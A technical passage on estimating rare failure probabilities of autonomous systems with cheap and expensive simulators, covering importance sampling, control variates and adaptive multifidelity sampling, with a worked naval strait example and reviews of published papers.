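Peherstorfer and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased without any guarantee on the accuracy of the low-fidelity simulator. Their algorithm needs only the inputs and outputs of both simulators, not their code. Peherstorfer and colleagues report speedups of up to several orders of magnitude, but the baseline is importance sampling that uses high-fidelity runs for every step, including finding the failures used to fit the sampling distribution. In the strait, collecting even 100 failures that way would take about 100,000 hours, as long as plain random sampling needs to produce the whole estimate.

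A statistical model can replace the low-fidelity simulator. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) describes the same steps with a Gaussian process surrogate fitted to a limited number of high-fidelity runs.

Fitting a distribution to a small number of flagged scenarios lets a tester generate many more. In the strait, a tester with 200 flagged scenarios can draw thousands of new ones from the mixture with very little computation. But 200 is a small sample for fitting the mixture. If 20 numbers describe a scenario, a single Gaussian cluster has 210 variances and covariances to estimate, and a scenario with a separate gust at every time step may need thousands of numbers. The 2016 algorithm can add low-fidelity runs when too few scenarios fail, and if none fail it uses the operating distribution instead.

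A Gaussian density never quite reaches zero, so the mixture formally meets the support condition, but this may help very little. Suppose crossings differ only in cross-current, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 knot. The low-fidelity simulator flags crossings with about 3 knots of eastward current, and the fitted Gaussian is centered there with a standard deviation of 0.3 knots. If the vessel also fails in 3 knots of westward current, and the low-fidelity simulator misses this, the fitted density at that point is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The estimate is still unbiased, but no tester will ever draw the westward crossings needed to correct it.

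A poorly fitted simplified model can make the estimate much worse than plain random sampling would. In *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation*, Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox (2017) estimated how often a vibrating beam of uncertain length would bend too far, an event with a probability of about 0.05%. They built one simplified model from simulations at 100 different lengths and another from a single length. The 100-length model led to a biasing distribution about as good as one from the full simulation. With the single-length model, the mean squared error, divided by the square of the true probability, stayed near 1 even after 100,000 high-fidelity runs, which is no better than always estimating zero. Plain random sampling with as many runs would have reduced that figure to about 0.02, a relative standard error of 14%.

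That paper's remedy is to build a biasing distribution from each available model and sample from a mixture of them. With k models and the best settings, the variance is at most k times that of the best single model. On the beam, the mixture performed about as well as the good model alone, and the tester did not need to know which model was good. Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2019), in *Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators*, instead make a separate estimate with each biasing distribution and combine the results. The combined estimate is unbiased, and its error is no larger than that of any single estimate. Neither approach helps with a failure that every fast model misses. For example, if a program has three fast simulators and none models radar clutter, all three will miss a failure that occurs when clutter hides a fishing boat.

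### What missed failures do to the estimate

In the strait, the most direct biasing distribution draws only flagged scenarios, in the proportions in which they occur in operation. They make up 0.2% of the operating distribution, so each has a weight of 0.002. The tester runs 1,000 of them in high fidelity and about 400 fail. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.002, or 0.00080, with a standard error of

0.002 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.00003

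The 95% confidence interval is about 0.00074 to 0.00086, far below the true value of 0.001. This biasing distribution violates the support condition because it never draws the 20 missed failures per 100,000 scenarios, and the problem can't be detected from the 1,000 results.

Testers can restore the condition by drawing a share a of the runs from the full operating distribution and the rest from the flagged scenarios, a precaution known as defensive importance sampling. A missed failure then has a weight of 1/a, and a failure among the flagged scenarios has a weight of about 0.002 / (1 − a). The variance per run becomes approximately

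1.6 × 10⁻⁶ / (1 − a) + 2 × 10⁻⁴ / a − 10⁻⁶

The part divided by 1 − a comes from failures that both simulators show, and the part divided by a comes from missed failures. Plain random sampling has a variance per run of about 10⁻³.

A tester who trusts the low-fidelity simulator might set a to 0.1, but the variance is then 0.002, twice as high as with plain sampling. Setting a to 0.5 makes the variance 2.5 times lower than with plain sampling. The best value is about 0.92, which makes it 4.2 times lower and reduces the runs needed for a 10% relative error from 99,900 to about 23,600. So even with a recall of 0.8, the best plan draws about 92% of the high-fidelity runs without using the low-fidelity simulator.

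The result for a = 0.1 is easier to understand by imagining a hundred testers who each make 1,000 runs. Each tester draws about 100 scenarios from the operating distribution, with a 2% chance that one of them is a missed failure. About 98 testers see no missed failures and report roughly 0.0008 with a small standard error. The other two see one, which has a weight of 10 and adds 10 / 1,000 to the estimate, so they report about 0.0108. The average over all hundred is 0.001, which matches the theory, but no individual tester is close. A single very large weight is a warning sign, but about 98 of the testers would not see one.

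A tester who doesn't know the recall can still limit the variance by drawing a fraction a of the runs from the operating distribution. Every scenario then keeps at least a times its original probability, so the variance cannot exceed about 1/a times that of plain sampling. If half the runs are drawn this way, the variance at most about doubles, however bad the low-fidelity simulator is.

There is also a limit on what the tester can gain. Missed failures have a total probability of (1 − recall) × p. Even if nearly all runs come from the operating distribution, these failures add about that much to the variance per run, while the variance of plain sampling is about p. The improvement therefore cannot exceed about

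1 / (1 − recall)

which is 5 in the strait. If the low-fidelity simulator flagged the same 0.2% of scenarios but missed no failures, the tester could set a to zero and cut the variance about 1,000 times. The table shows the values in between, always with 0.2% of scenarios flagged.

| Recall | Best share a | High-fidelity runs for 10% relative error | Improvement over plain sampling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
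| 0.8 | 0.92 | 23,600 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 12,800 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 7,000 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 2,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | about 1,000 | none |

These figures exclude the time for low-fidelity runs. At a recall of 0.8, the tester needs about 1,900 flagged scenarios, and finding that many takes another 9,500 hours in the low-fidelity simulator. Fitting a distribution to 200 of them avoids most of this time, but the match is less exact.

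The ceiling applies when the tester cannot tell which unflagged scenarios are more suspicious. If most missed failures look like near misses in low fidelity, a biasing distribution that favors near misses can do better than the figures in the table. This bias won't help with the lost fishing boat, because the low-fidelity simulator may show it as a wide pass.

### How much to spend on the cheap simulator

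Improving the low-fidelity simulator takes resources that the tester could use for high-fidelity runs, so an improvement is worth making for this purpose only if it saves more than it takes, counting any slowdown of the low-fidelity runs. In the strait, raising recall from 0.8 to 0.9 would save about 10,800 hours on every estimate with a 10% error, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 would save about 5,000.

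Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, treat this trade-off as an optimization problem. They choose the surrogate fidelity that minimizes the total computing time for training the surrogate and then running the high-fidelity simulator, subject to a limit on the error of the final estimate. They call such a surrogate context-aware because its accuracy depends on the calculation it is used for. A surrogate that replaces the high-fidelity simulator needs to be much more accurate than one that only helps choose which cases to run on it.

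To solve the problem, they need to know how the quality of the biasing distribution affects the number of runs. They use a known bound:

mean squared error ≤ (4F² / m) (χ² + 1)

Here F is the largest absolute value that the averaged quantity can take, and χ² is the variance of the weights. The effective sample size is m/(χ² + 1). If the weights have a variance of 9, 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 100.

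Alsup and Peherstorfer then bound χ² + 1 by the product of two factors, one measuring how far the surrogate departs from the expensive model and the other how far the biasing distribution departs from the surrogate. Their biasing distribution is a single Gaussian centered on the surrogate's most probable point, so it generally cannot match the surrogate exactly. Training the surrogate further reduces the first factor but does not remove this mismatch, so beyond some point it hardly reduces the number of expensive runs. In their two numerical examples, the best surrogates were less accurate than the usual tolerances would allow and cut the running time by up to a factor of ten.

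The principle is easier to apply to failure testing than the formula. The paper addresses inverse problems, which involve inferring unknown quantities from measurements, and its bound is very loose for rare events. For plain random sampling in the strait, χ² is zero and F is 1, so the bound is 4/m, about 4,000 times the true variance. The theory also requires an estimate of how the surrogate's error falls as its fidelity rises. A developer who adds a radar model to a vessel simulator can estimate the work involved, but seldom knows in advance how many missed failures the radar model will recover.

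### Drawing near misses more often

Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use more of the low-fidelity result than a pass or a fail. Their method needs a margin h(x) that is negative for a failure and positive otherwise. For the vessel, it could be the closest distance to another ship minus the permitted minimum, on a suitable scale. The biasing distribution is

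q(x) = (1/Z) exp(−ℓ tanh h(x)) π(x)

The function tanh squeezes the margin into the range from −1 to 1. The method therefore multiplies the probability of a clear failure by e^ℓ, that of a clear success by e^−ℓ, and that of a near miss by a factor in between. Z then scales the total back to 1. The tester estimates Z from many low-fidelity runs, about a million in the experiments, and sets ℓ to decide how strongly to favor failures. At ℓ = 3.26, used in one of the tests, the method favors a clear failure over a clear success by a factor of about 680. Every possible scenario keeps a nonzero probability, so the support condition always holds.

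Cheng and Doostan draw scenarios from q with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From a starting scenario, the algorithm takes a small step in the direction in which q rises fastest, adds a random disturbance, and accepts or rejects the new scenario by a rule that makes the scenarios follow q in the long run. The number of steps grows only with the cube root of the number of inputs, so the algorithm suits scenarios with hundreds of inputs better than a Gaussian mixture does. However, it needs the derivative of the low-fidelity margin. A beam equation has a derivative, but a mission simulator may not, because its result can jump when a small change in the scenario makes the vessel pass a ferry on the other side.

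Missed failures appear explicitly in their approximate bound on the variance:

variance ≲ (1/N) [1 + (e^ℓ − 1) P_flagged] [p + (e^ℓ − 1) P_missed] − p²/N

N is the number of high-fidelity runs, P_flagged is the probability of a flagged scenario, and P_missed is the probability of a missed failure. A higher ℓ concentrates the runs on flagged scenarios but multiplies the penalty for each missed failure.

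Suppose every low-fidelity outcome in the strait example is either a clear failure or a clear success. The method then has only two probabilities to set, as the defensive mixture does, and its best result is the same 4.2-fold improvement, at an ℓ of about 1.9. At ℓ = 5, the variance is nine times that of plain random sampling. The method can improve on the mixture only if some of the failures that the low-fidelity simulator misses appear in it as near misses.

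Choosing ℓ is therefore critical, and Cheng and Doostan offer two methods. The first uses a small set of high-fidelity pilot runs, 100 in their experiments. In the strait, 100 runs would contain no failure nine times out of ten, leaving no failures to use in the calculation. The second uses only low-fidelity runs and treats every flagged scenario as a real failure. This assumes that the low-fidelity simulator misses nothing, and in the clear-cut version of the strait it would recommend an ever higher ℓ. Cheng and Doostan acknowledge that either method can give an ℓ that differs from the best value, and they leave the problem open.

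They tested the method on standard engineering problems, measuring error as a percentage of the true failure probability:

| Test problem | Inputs | Error of the low-fidelity model alone | Error with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow through a borehole | 8 | 5% | 0.3% |
| The same, with rarer failures and a worse low-fidelity model | 8 | 36% | 1% |
| Artificial function | 1,000 | 64% | about 20% |

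The borehole result depended on ℓ. At two higher values of ℓ, the error stayed between 5% and 8%, no better than with the low-fidelity model alone. On a composite beam with four inputs, choosing ℓ from low-fidelity runs worked better than choosing it from pilot runs. In a heat-flow problem with 400 inputs and a neural network as the low-fidelity model, the method reduced the error from 85% to 65% with fewer than 100 high-fidelity runs.

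The estimates for the artificial function and for heat flow were also off by about 2% on average. In theory, the estimates are unbiased, but this assumes exact draws from q, and the Langevin algorithm produces only approximate ones. For the artificial function, the method clearly outperformed plain sampling only up to about 300 high-fidelity runs.

The failure probabilities in these experiments were mostly between 1% and 5%, at least ten times that of the strait. Cheng and Doostan also adjusted the low-fidelity failure threshold so that the low-fidelity model would fail about as often as the high-fidelity one, which requires a rough idea of the failure probability in advance. They ignored the computing time of low-fidelity runs, but a million of them would take 10,000 hours in the strait. The experiments modeled beams, boreholes and heated plates, whose outputs usually change smoothly with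 their inputs, so a slightly wrong low-fidelity model tends to misplace the edge of the failure region rather than miss a region entirely. Autonomy software makes decisions, and its outputs may not change smoothly, so a slightly wrong model could miss an entire failure region.

### Reusing a biasing distribution, and when to prefer the method

Some of the methods that Chaudhuri and Willcox review make failures easier to find. Multilevel subset simulation approaches the failure region in stages, moving to more detailed simulators as it proceeds. For the vessel, a tester could begin with passes closer than 2 kilometers, which are common, then use those scenarios to find passes closer than 1 kilometer, and so on down to the actual limit. This helps when failures are so rare that even the low-fidelity simulator produces hardly any, but the search still starts from what that simulator can represent.

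Importance sampling can also measure how bad the failures are. A failure probability counts a pass one meter inside the limit the same as a collision. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe how to use the same weights to estimate the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average severity of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 0.1% of crossings. An admiral deciding where to send the vessel may care more about that average than about the failure probability.

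The review also covers the reuse of old biasing distributions when engineers change a design slightly. Reuse could also help with autonomy software that changes every few weeks. The distribution that found failures in last month's version is a reasonable starting point for this month's, and the weights remain correct because they do not depend on the software. The tester still has to make new high-fidelity runs. Some of these should come from the operating distribution, because a new version may fail where the old one never did.

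Chaudhuri and Willcox recommend importance sampling when the answer depends on small, localized regions of rare events, and control variates when the low-fidelity model gives accurate information across the whole range of scenarios. Some methods combine the two. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes one that samples from a mixture and then uses the high-fidelity runs to correct the surrogate's estimate.

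## Correct many cheap runs with a few expensive ones

Unlike importance sampling, control variates don't change the operating distribution. The tester runs a small random sample of scenarios in both simulators, measures how the results differ, and uses the difference to correct the results of a much larger sample from the low-fidelity simulator.

With this method, no error in the low-fidelity simulator can bias the estimate. The tester also only needs to be able to draw scenarios at random, not to know the probability of each one. That suits a navy that has a scenario generator or recordings of ship traffic but no formula for scenario probabilities.

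### How the correction works

Let Y be 1 if a scenario fails in high fidelity and 0 if it does not, and let L be 1 if the low-fidelity simulator flags it and 0 otherwise. The tester draws N scenarios from the operating distribution, runs all of them in low fidelity and runs n of them in high fidelity as well. The estimate of the failure probability is

estimate = Ȳₙ + β (L̄_N − L̄ₙ)

Here Ȳₙ is the share of the n paired scenarios that fail in high fidelity, L̄ₙ is the share of the same scenarios that the low-fidelity simulator flags, and L̄_N is the share it flags among all N scenarios. The coefficient β sets the strength of the correction.

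Suppose the tester runs 10,000 crossings of the strait in both simulators. By chance, 13 fail in high fidelity, although the expected number is 10, and the low-fidelity simulator flags 26. A much larger low-fidelity sample puts the flag rate at 0.2%, so 10,000 crossings should contain about 20 flagged ones. The paired sample was evidently harder than usual. With β = 0.4, the corrected estimate is

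0.0013 + 0.4 × (0.0020 − 0.0026) = 0.00106

which is much closer to the true value of 0.001 than the uncorrected 0.0013.

L̄_N and L̄ₙ have the same expected value, so the bracket is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β. Peherstorfer and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the accuracy of the low-fidelity model, so the estimate would be unbiased even if that model flagged crossings at random.

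The guarantee holds only if the pairs are a random sample from the operating distribution. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to robot manipulation, under the name prediction-powered inference, and selects the environments for real trials uniformly at random. The team at Keyport instead chose scenarios near predicted boundaries, so it could not have used its 24 runs in the water to correct a failure rate from simulation.

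### The best coefficient

In the strait, setting β = 1, the obvious choice, is worse than having no low-fidelity simulator. This setting adds the average difference between the simulators to the low-fidelity failure rate. The two simulators give different results in 140 of 100,000 scenarios, so the difference has a variance of about 0.0014 per run, compared with about 0.001 for Y alone. The tester would therefore need 40% more high-fidelity runs than with plain random sampling for the same precision. This happens because most flagged scenarios in the strait are spurious, and a coefficient of 1 counts each of them as a full failure.

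If N is so large that L̄_N hardly varies, the variance of the estimate is the variance of Y − βL divided by n:

variance = [Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, L) + β² Var(L)] / n

The covariance, Cov(Y, L), is positive when the two simulators tend to fail in the same scenarios. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best coefficient:

β = Cov(Y, L) / Var(L)

For rare failures this is almost the same as the precision, 0.4 in the strait, so each flagged scenario counts as 0.4 of a failure. With this coefficient, the variance becomes

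variance = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the two results, Cov(Y, L) / √(Var(Y) Var(L)). The correction therefore removes a share ρ² of the variance. When N is not so large, the factor is 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N), so a tester with only twice as many low-fidelity runs as pairs gets half the possible reduction.

With the best β, the variance can't exceed that of plain sampling with the same number of high-fidelity runs. If the two simulators' results are uncorrelated, the best β is zero and the tester has wasted only the low-fidelity runs. Importance sampling can increase the variance, as it did in the strait example, where trusting the low-fidelity simulator too much doubled it.

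A low-fidelity model can be inaccurate and still correlate highly with a detailed one. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that a model can have a systematic bias and still follow the detailed model's trends. If a simulator's passing distances were all exactly 200 meters too short, they would correlate perfectly with the true distances.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Low-fidelity runs also take time, and the tester has to decide how many to buy. Let h and c be the hours for a high-fidelity and a low-fidelity run, so the total is nh + Nc. The multifidelity Monte Carlo method that Peherstorfer and colleagues describe chooses n, N and β together to minimize the variance for a given total. With two simulators, the best ratio is

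N / n = √( (h / c) × ρ² / (1 − ρ²) )

as long as this comes to at least 1. The variance, divided by that of plain high-fidelity sampling at the same total cost, is then

( √(1 − ρ²) + √(ρ² c / h) )²

The first term comes from the variation that the low-fidelity simulator does not account for, and the second from the time needed to run it. The method saves time only if the sum inside the brackets is below 1. This requires ρ² to exceed about 0.04 when a high-fidelity run takes 100 times as long as a low-fidelity one, and about 0.33 when it takes only ten times as long.

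The method extends to several simulators. *Covariance Expressions for Multi-Fidelity Sampling with Multi-Output, Multi-Statistic Estimators* (2023) gives an aerospace example based on a 2018 NASA flight test of a deployable heat shield. The detailed trajectory simulation takes 219 seconds per run, the same program with a coarser time step takes 2.8 seconds, and a statistical model trained on 250 detailed runs takes 0.0007 seconds. Earlier work on this flight used control variates to estimate the averages of 15 quantities, such as latitude and speed at touchdown.

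The value of each extra simulator depends on the others. In the formula for several models, a fast simulator contributes through what it adds to the correlation, so two fast simulators that make the same errors are little more useful than one.

### Why rare failures weaken the correction

For a yes/no failure, the correlation reduces to recall and precision. The covariance is the probability that both simulators fail minus the product of their failure rates, and for rare failures that product is negligible. The two variances are then almost equal to the failure rates themselves, so

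ρ² ≈ P(both fail)² / [P(high fidelity fails) × P(low fidelity fails)]

One factor of P(both fail) divided by the high-fidelity rate is the recall. The other divided by the low-fidelity rate is the precision. Hence

ρ² ≈ recall × precision

Iyanda and Arief prove this approximation as the limit of an exact formula. In the strait, the exact formula gives 0.319 and the approximation gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Even with unlimited low-fidelity runs, the correction removes less than a third of the variance.

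The table shows the factor by which the variance falls for each combination. The last column compares methods at the same total run time, with each high-fidelity run taking 100 times as long as a low-fidelity one.

| Recall | Precision | ρ² | Improvement if low-fidelity runs are free | Improvement at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.65 |
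| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 50 | 17 |

For the strait, in the first row, the best plan uses about seven low-fidelity runs for each high-fidelity one. Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 72,700 high-fidelity and 498,000 low-fidelity runs, or 77,600 hours in total. Plain sampling takes 99,900 hours. The defensive version of importance sampling needed about 33,100 hours, including its low-fidelity runs.

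In the second row, the low-fidelity simulator still flags 0.2% of scenarios but misses no failures. This improves importance sampling by a factor of about 1,000, but control variates by a factor of at most two. Control variates gain less because the tester still draws the high-fidelity runs from the operating distribution, and 998 out of 1,000 of them simulate crossings in which neither simulator shows a failure.

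The correction also becomes less effective as the autonomy software improves. Suppose a new version fails in 0.01% of crossings instead of 0.1%, while the low-fidelity simulator keeps its recall of 0.8 and produces spurious failures in 0.12% of crossings. Precision falls to about 0.06 and ρ² to about 0.05, so the low-fidelity runs save barely more computation than they use. Iyanda and Arief show that this happens whenever the rate of spurious failures stays constant while real failures become rarer.

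Cheng and Doostan, who favor importance sampling, object that control variates need highly correlated models and an accurate estimate of the covariance. The second requirement is hard to meet when failures are rare, because the tester has to estimate β and can learn how often the simulators fail together only from the failures in the paired sample. In simulations by Iyanda and Arief, samples with only about two failures could give a higher variance than plain sampling and confidence intervals that were too narrow. The intervals became reliable from about twenty failures onward, which in the strait would take about 20,000 hours of high-fidelity simulation.

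### Why averages correlate better than failures

Developers often quote the correlation between two simulators for a continuous measure, such as the closest distance to another ship. This correlation is usually much higher than the correlation between the simulators' failures. Most of the variation in distance comes from ordinary crossings, where one ship passes at 3 kilometers and another at 800 meters, and any reasonable simulator will reproduce that difference. An error of 50 meters hardly affects the correlation in distance, but it can change whether a crossing close to the limit counts as a failure.

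Iyanda and Arief give an example with two jointly normal quantities whose correlation is 0.98. For the average of the continuous quantity, ρ² is 0.96, and the correction could cut the variance by a factor of 25. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the best yes/no control variate from the same data has a ρ² of only 0.54, and for a one-in-a-million event it is 0.38. When two jointly normal quantities have a correlation below 1, the more extreme a value of one is, the less likely the other is to be equally extreme.

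The joint normal distribution is an assumption, and the simulators may agree better in the tail if a shared cause produces the extreme cases. In a simulated power grid, Iyanda and Arief trained statistical models to predict outages from temperature, load forecasts and storms. The best model, trained mostly on extreme days, kept a ρ² of 0.60 or more as the outage probability fell from one in a thousand to one in a million. The same type of model trained on ordinary days had a ρ² of 0.34 at one in a thousand, 0.05 at one in ten thousand and zero beyond that. Tuning a low-fidelity vessel model until it matches ordinary crossings might therefore do little to improve the estimate of rare failures.

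They also prove that the best control variate is the probability of failure given everything known before the high-fidelity run, which suggests a way to get more from the low-fidelity simulator. Suppose 100 of the 200 flagged crossings in the strait are very close passes, of which 75 fail in high fidelity, while only 5 of the other 100 do. A control variate that assigns 0.75 to each very close pass and 0.05 to each of the other flagged crossings raises ρ² from 0.32 to about 0.56.

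Giving near misses their own value adds far less. If they made up 0.5% of crossings and included half of the missed failures, only one near miss in 50 would fail, and ρ² would rise by about 0.002.

The information that the low-fidelity simulator leaves out limits how much any such refinement can help. In the power-grid study, ρ² could reach at most about 0.64, and doubling the random variation that the predictors could not capture lowered that limit to 0.38. Radar clutter limits ρ² in the same way in the strait if the low-fidelity simulator does not model it.

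Testers who care about severity can apply the correction to how far each scenario exceeds a threshold. Chaudhuri and Willcox use this as another way to estimate the conditional value-at-risk. The simulators then have to agree on the size of the excess. Because the excess is zero in nearly every crossing, a high correlation across ordinary crossings again doesn't guarantee that agreement.

### Pairing simulated and real drives

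The correction works the same way when real tests replace the high-fidelity simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried it on an Nvidia self-driving system in *Sim2Val*. Their simulator reconstructs a recorded drive, replays its first two seconds, and then lets the driving software control the car for eight seconds. Each real drive through an intersection or along a curvy road therefore has a simulated counterpart that starts from the same situation.

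For intersections, they had 138 such pairs and 781 more scenarios that they ran only in simulation. They estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle, and the simulated and real results for this measure had a correlation of 0.995. The correction reduced the variance by 83%, so plain averaging would have needed 807 real drives to be equally precise. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs, the correction reduced the variance for the same measure by about 70%.

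A correlation of 0.995 could in principle reduce the variance by a factor of 100. Luo and colleagues reduced it by a factor of six because they had too few simulated drives. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations, even a perfect simulator could have removed at most 85% of the variance.

This result is weak evidence about rare failures, because every drive gives a distance to the nearest vehicle, while a rare failure is a yes/no outcome that few drives contain. A driving system could keep a comfortable average distance and still hit something once in a thousand intersections, and 138 drives would probably contain no such collision.

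Two other experiments in the paper gave weaker results. One used a fast simulation, in which other cars follow fixed paths, to correct a slower one in which they react. At intersections, the measure was whether the time to collision fell below one second, and the correlation for this yes/no outcome was only about 0.43. Luo and colleagues used 565 pairs and 1,320 extra fast runs, for which their formula gives a variance reduction of about 13%. They improved on the direct correction by training a small neural network to predict the slower result from the fast one and from features of the scene.

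The other experiment measured how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands. Simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07, so the direct correction achieved almost nothing. A trained predictor raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it took 50 of the 200 pairs. Luo and colleagues calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real tests, and describe this as equivalent to 38% more testing. With the 50 training pairs, the total is 195, so the method saves about five tests unless the training data come from somewhere else.

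Luo and colleagues do not present the method as a test for rare failures. They call measures of the tail a critical part of validation but leave them to future work. They also warn that the theory assumes random samples, while real test programs tend to collect interesting cases.

Test ranges could create similar pairs by recording each live run and replaying it in simulation. The correlation would depend on how completely the recording captures the conditions. With tidal data as poor as Keyport's, a replay would start from the right place but drift from the real run. The method could still make good use of scarce range time for measures such as mission duration or distance from a planned route, where every run gives an informative value.

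### Joining the correction to importance sampling

With control variates alone, most high-fidelity runs are of scenarios without failures. Importance sampling can shift these runs toward scenarios where failures are likely. *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (2021) combined the two methods for rare events. The tester draws scenarios from a biasing distribution, weights the results, and corrects them with the low-fidelity simulator.

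In the strait, combining the defensive mixture with the best correction would help only slightly. The mixture alone reduced the variance by a factor of 4.2, and adding the correction would raise this to about 4.4. The correction reduces the uncertainty about how many flagged scenarios are real failures, but most of the remaining variance comes from failures that the low-fidelity simulator misses, which the correction doesn't address.

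*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, published by Renganathan and Booth in March 2026, replaces the separate low-fidelity simulator with a surrogate that keeps learning from the high-fidelity runs. Let I(x) be 1 if scenario x fails in high fidelity and S(x) be 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure. The failure probability splits exactly into two parts:

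p = Σ S(x) π(x) + Σ [I(x) − S(x)] π(x)

The first part is the failure probability according to the surrogate. The second, the residual, is the surrogate's error, with missed failures counting as +1 and spurious ones as −1. The method estimates both with importance sampling:

1. The tester runs a few random scenarios in high fidelity, between 5 and 50 in the experiments.
2. A Gaussian process, a surrogate that also reports its own uncertainty, fits these results and gives each scenario a probability of failure.
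3. The method builds a biasing distribution that favors scenarios with a high predicted probability of failure. It mixes in a share of the operating distribution, which shrinks slowly, so that the search never stops looking elsewhere.
4. The tester draws five new scenarios from this mixture, runs them in high fidelity, refits the surrogate and repeats the process.
5. A very large sample of surrogate predictions gives the first part of the estimate, and the high-fidelity runs give the residual. The weights take into account all the distributions used so far, so early runs still count.

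Most earlier methods spend some high-fidelity runs on training a surrogate and then need new ones for the estimate. Renganathan and Booth use every run for both. They tested the method ten times on each of four problems:

| Test problem | Inputs | Failure probability | High-fidelity runs until the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function, an artificial surface with four failure regions | 2 | 0.2% | about 100 |
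| The same, with a stricter threshold | 2 | 0.009% | about 200 |
| Four-branch function, a standard reliability test | 2 | 2.3% and 0.07% | a few hundred |
| Bending of a beam | 4 | 0.035% | about 75 |
| Bending and twisting of a shaft | 5 | 0.0005% | fewer than 100 |

Plain sampling would need about 286,000 runs for the beam and 21 million for the shaft to reach a 10% relative error. On the Herbie function, the first five runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the search found all four within 45 runs. Estimates from an earlier method based on Gaussian processes were consistently too high, and those from the new method without its surrogate were too low.

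These test problems, like Cheng and Doostan's, are much easier than testing autonomy software. Each is a continuous formula with at most five inputs, so a Gaussian process can learn the failure boundary from a few dozen points. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that their method scales poorly to many inputs, may slow down when the output changes abruptly, and does not naturally handle discrete choices.

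The residual correction adds the surrogate's prediction in full, which is the same as setting β to 1. This is proven to reduce the variance only if the surrogate part and the residual are not too negatively correlated. Under plain sampling with unlimited surrogate predictions, that condition requires a precision of at least about one half. The low-fidelity simulator in the strait has a precision of 0.4, so it would not meet the condition.

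Using the same runs to train the surrogate and to correct it causes a more serious problem. According to the formulas in the paper, the Gaussian process passes exactly through every high-fidelity result it was trained on, so the residual at those points is zero. Only the runs made since the last refit, at most five, can contribute a correction. The estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the surrogate. The usual proof that the correction removes bias does not apply, because it assumes that the surrogate was fixed before the tester drew the correcting runs. The good results show that the surrogate fit these smooth functions well, but they are not evidence that the residual would correct a bad surrogate.

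Iyanda and Arief avoid this by training their predictor on one set of runs and estimating the failure probability with another. A tester could do the same here by setting aside some high-fidelity runs and not using them to fit the surrogate. That would restore the guarantee but lose much of the saving from using every run twice.

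## Choose the simulator run by run

Screening, importance sampling and control variates all fix each simulator's role before testing starts. Suppose a tester screening the strait reruns 30 of the 200 flagged scenarios and finds that close passes near the ferry terminal are almost all spurious. By then the tester has finished the low-fidelity runs, and the remaining ferry scenarios are still on the list.

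Some engineers learn how the simulators differ while they test, and before each run they choose the scenario and simulator from which they expect to learn the most for the computing time. Chaudhuri and Willcox call this multifidelity active learning and treat it as a third family beside control variates and importance sampling. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, argue against using the simulators in a fixed order. They object that the backward algorithm of Koren and colleagues passes information only from low fidelity to high, so nothing learned in the high-fidelity runs improves the low-fidelity search, which limits the algorithm's efficiency.

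Unlike screening, a flexible method can also run the high-fidelity simulator on a scenario where the low-fidelity simulator shows no failure, if the outcome is uncertain enough.

### One statistical model for two simulators

Most of these methods use a Gaussian process to decide what to run. Suppose a tester has simulated crossings at several ferry speeds and noted how close the vessel came to the ferry each time. For an untested speed, the Gaussian process predicts the distance from the results at similar speeds, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. It also gives a standard deviation for the prediction, which is small close to a tested speed and grows further away. How quickly it grows depends on the length scale, the change in speed over which results are likely to stay similar. The software estimates the length scale from the runs so far.

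If the model predicts a closest distance of μ with standard deviation σ, and any distance below γ is a failure, the scenario's probability of failure is

p(x) = Φ( (γ − μ(x)) / σ(x) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a limit of 200 meters, a prediction of 400 meters and a standard deviation of 200 meters, it is 16%.

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, extend the model to several simulators. They treat each cheaper one as the high-fidelity simulator plus an error that varies from scenario to scenario:

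low(x) = high(x) + error(x)

The model uses one Gaussian process for the high-fidelity result and another for the error, and assumes that the two are independent. A low-fidelity run gives mixed information about both. Running the same scenario in both simulators separates them, and the model then uses the measured error to predict the error in similar scenarios. If the vessel passes 250 meters closer to a ferry in the low-fidelity simulator than in the high-fidelity one, the model predicts roughly the same error for the next ferry at a similar speed.

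Suppose that, before any run of a certain crossing, the model's standard deviation is 400 meters for the high-fidelity distance and 300 meters for the error. One low-fidelity run reduces the first figure to

(400 × 300) / √(400² + 300²) = 240 meters

The low-fidelity run removes 64% of the variance in 36 seconds of computing. A high-fidelity run would remove all of it but take an hour, so the low-fidelity run removes 64 times as much variance per hour. Repeating the low-fidelity run would add nothing, because a deterministic simulator would return the same distance. The remaining variance all comes from the low-fidelity simulator's error, and at this crossing only a high-fidelity run can remove it.

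### Waymo's test on recorded drives

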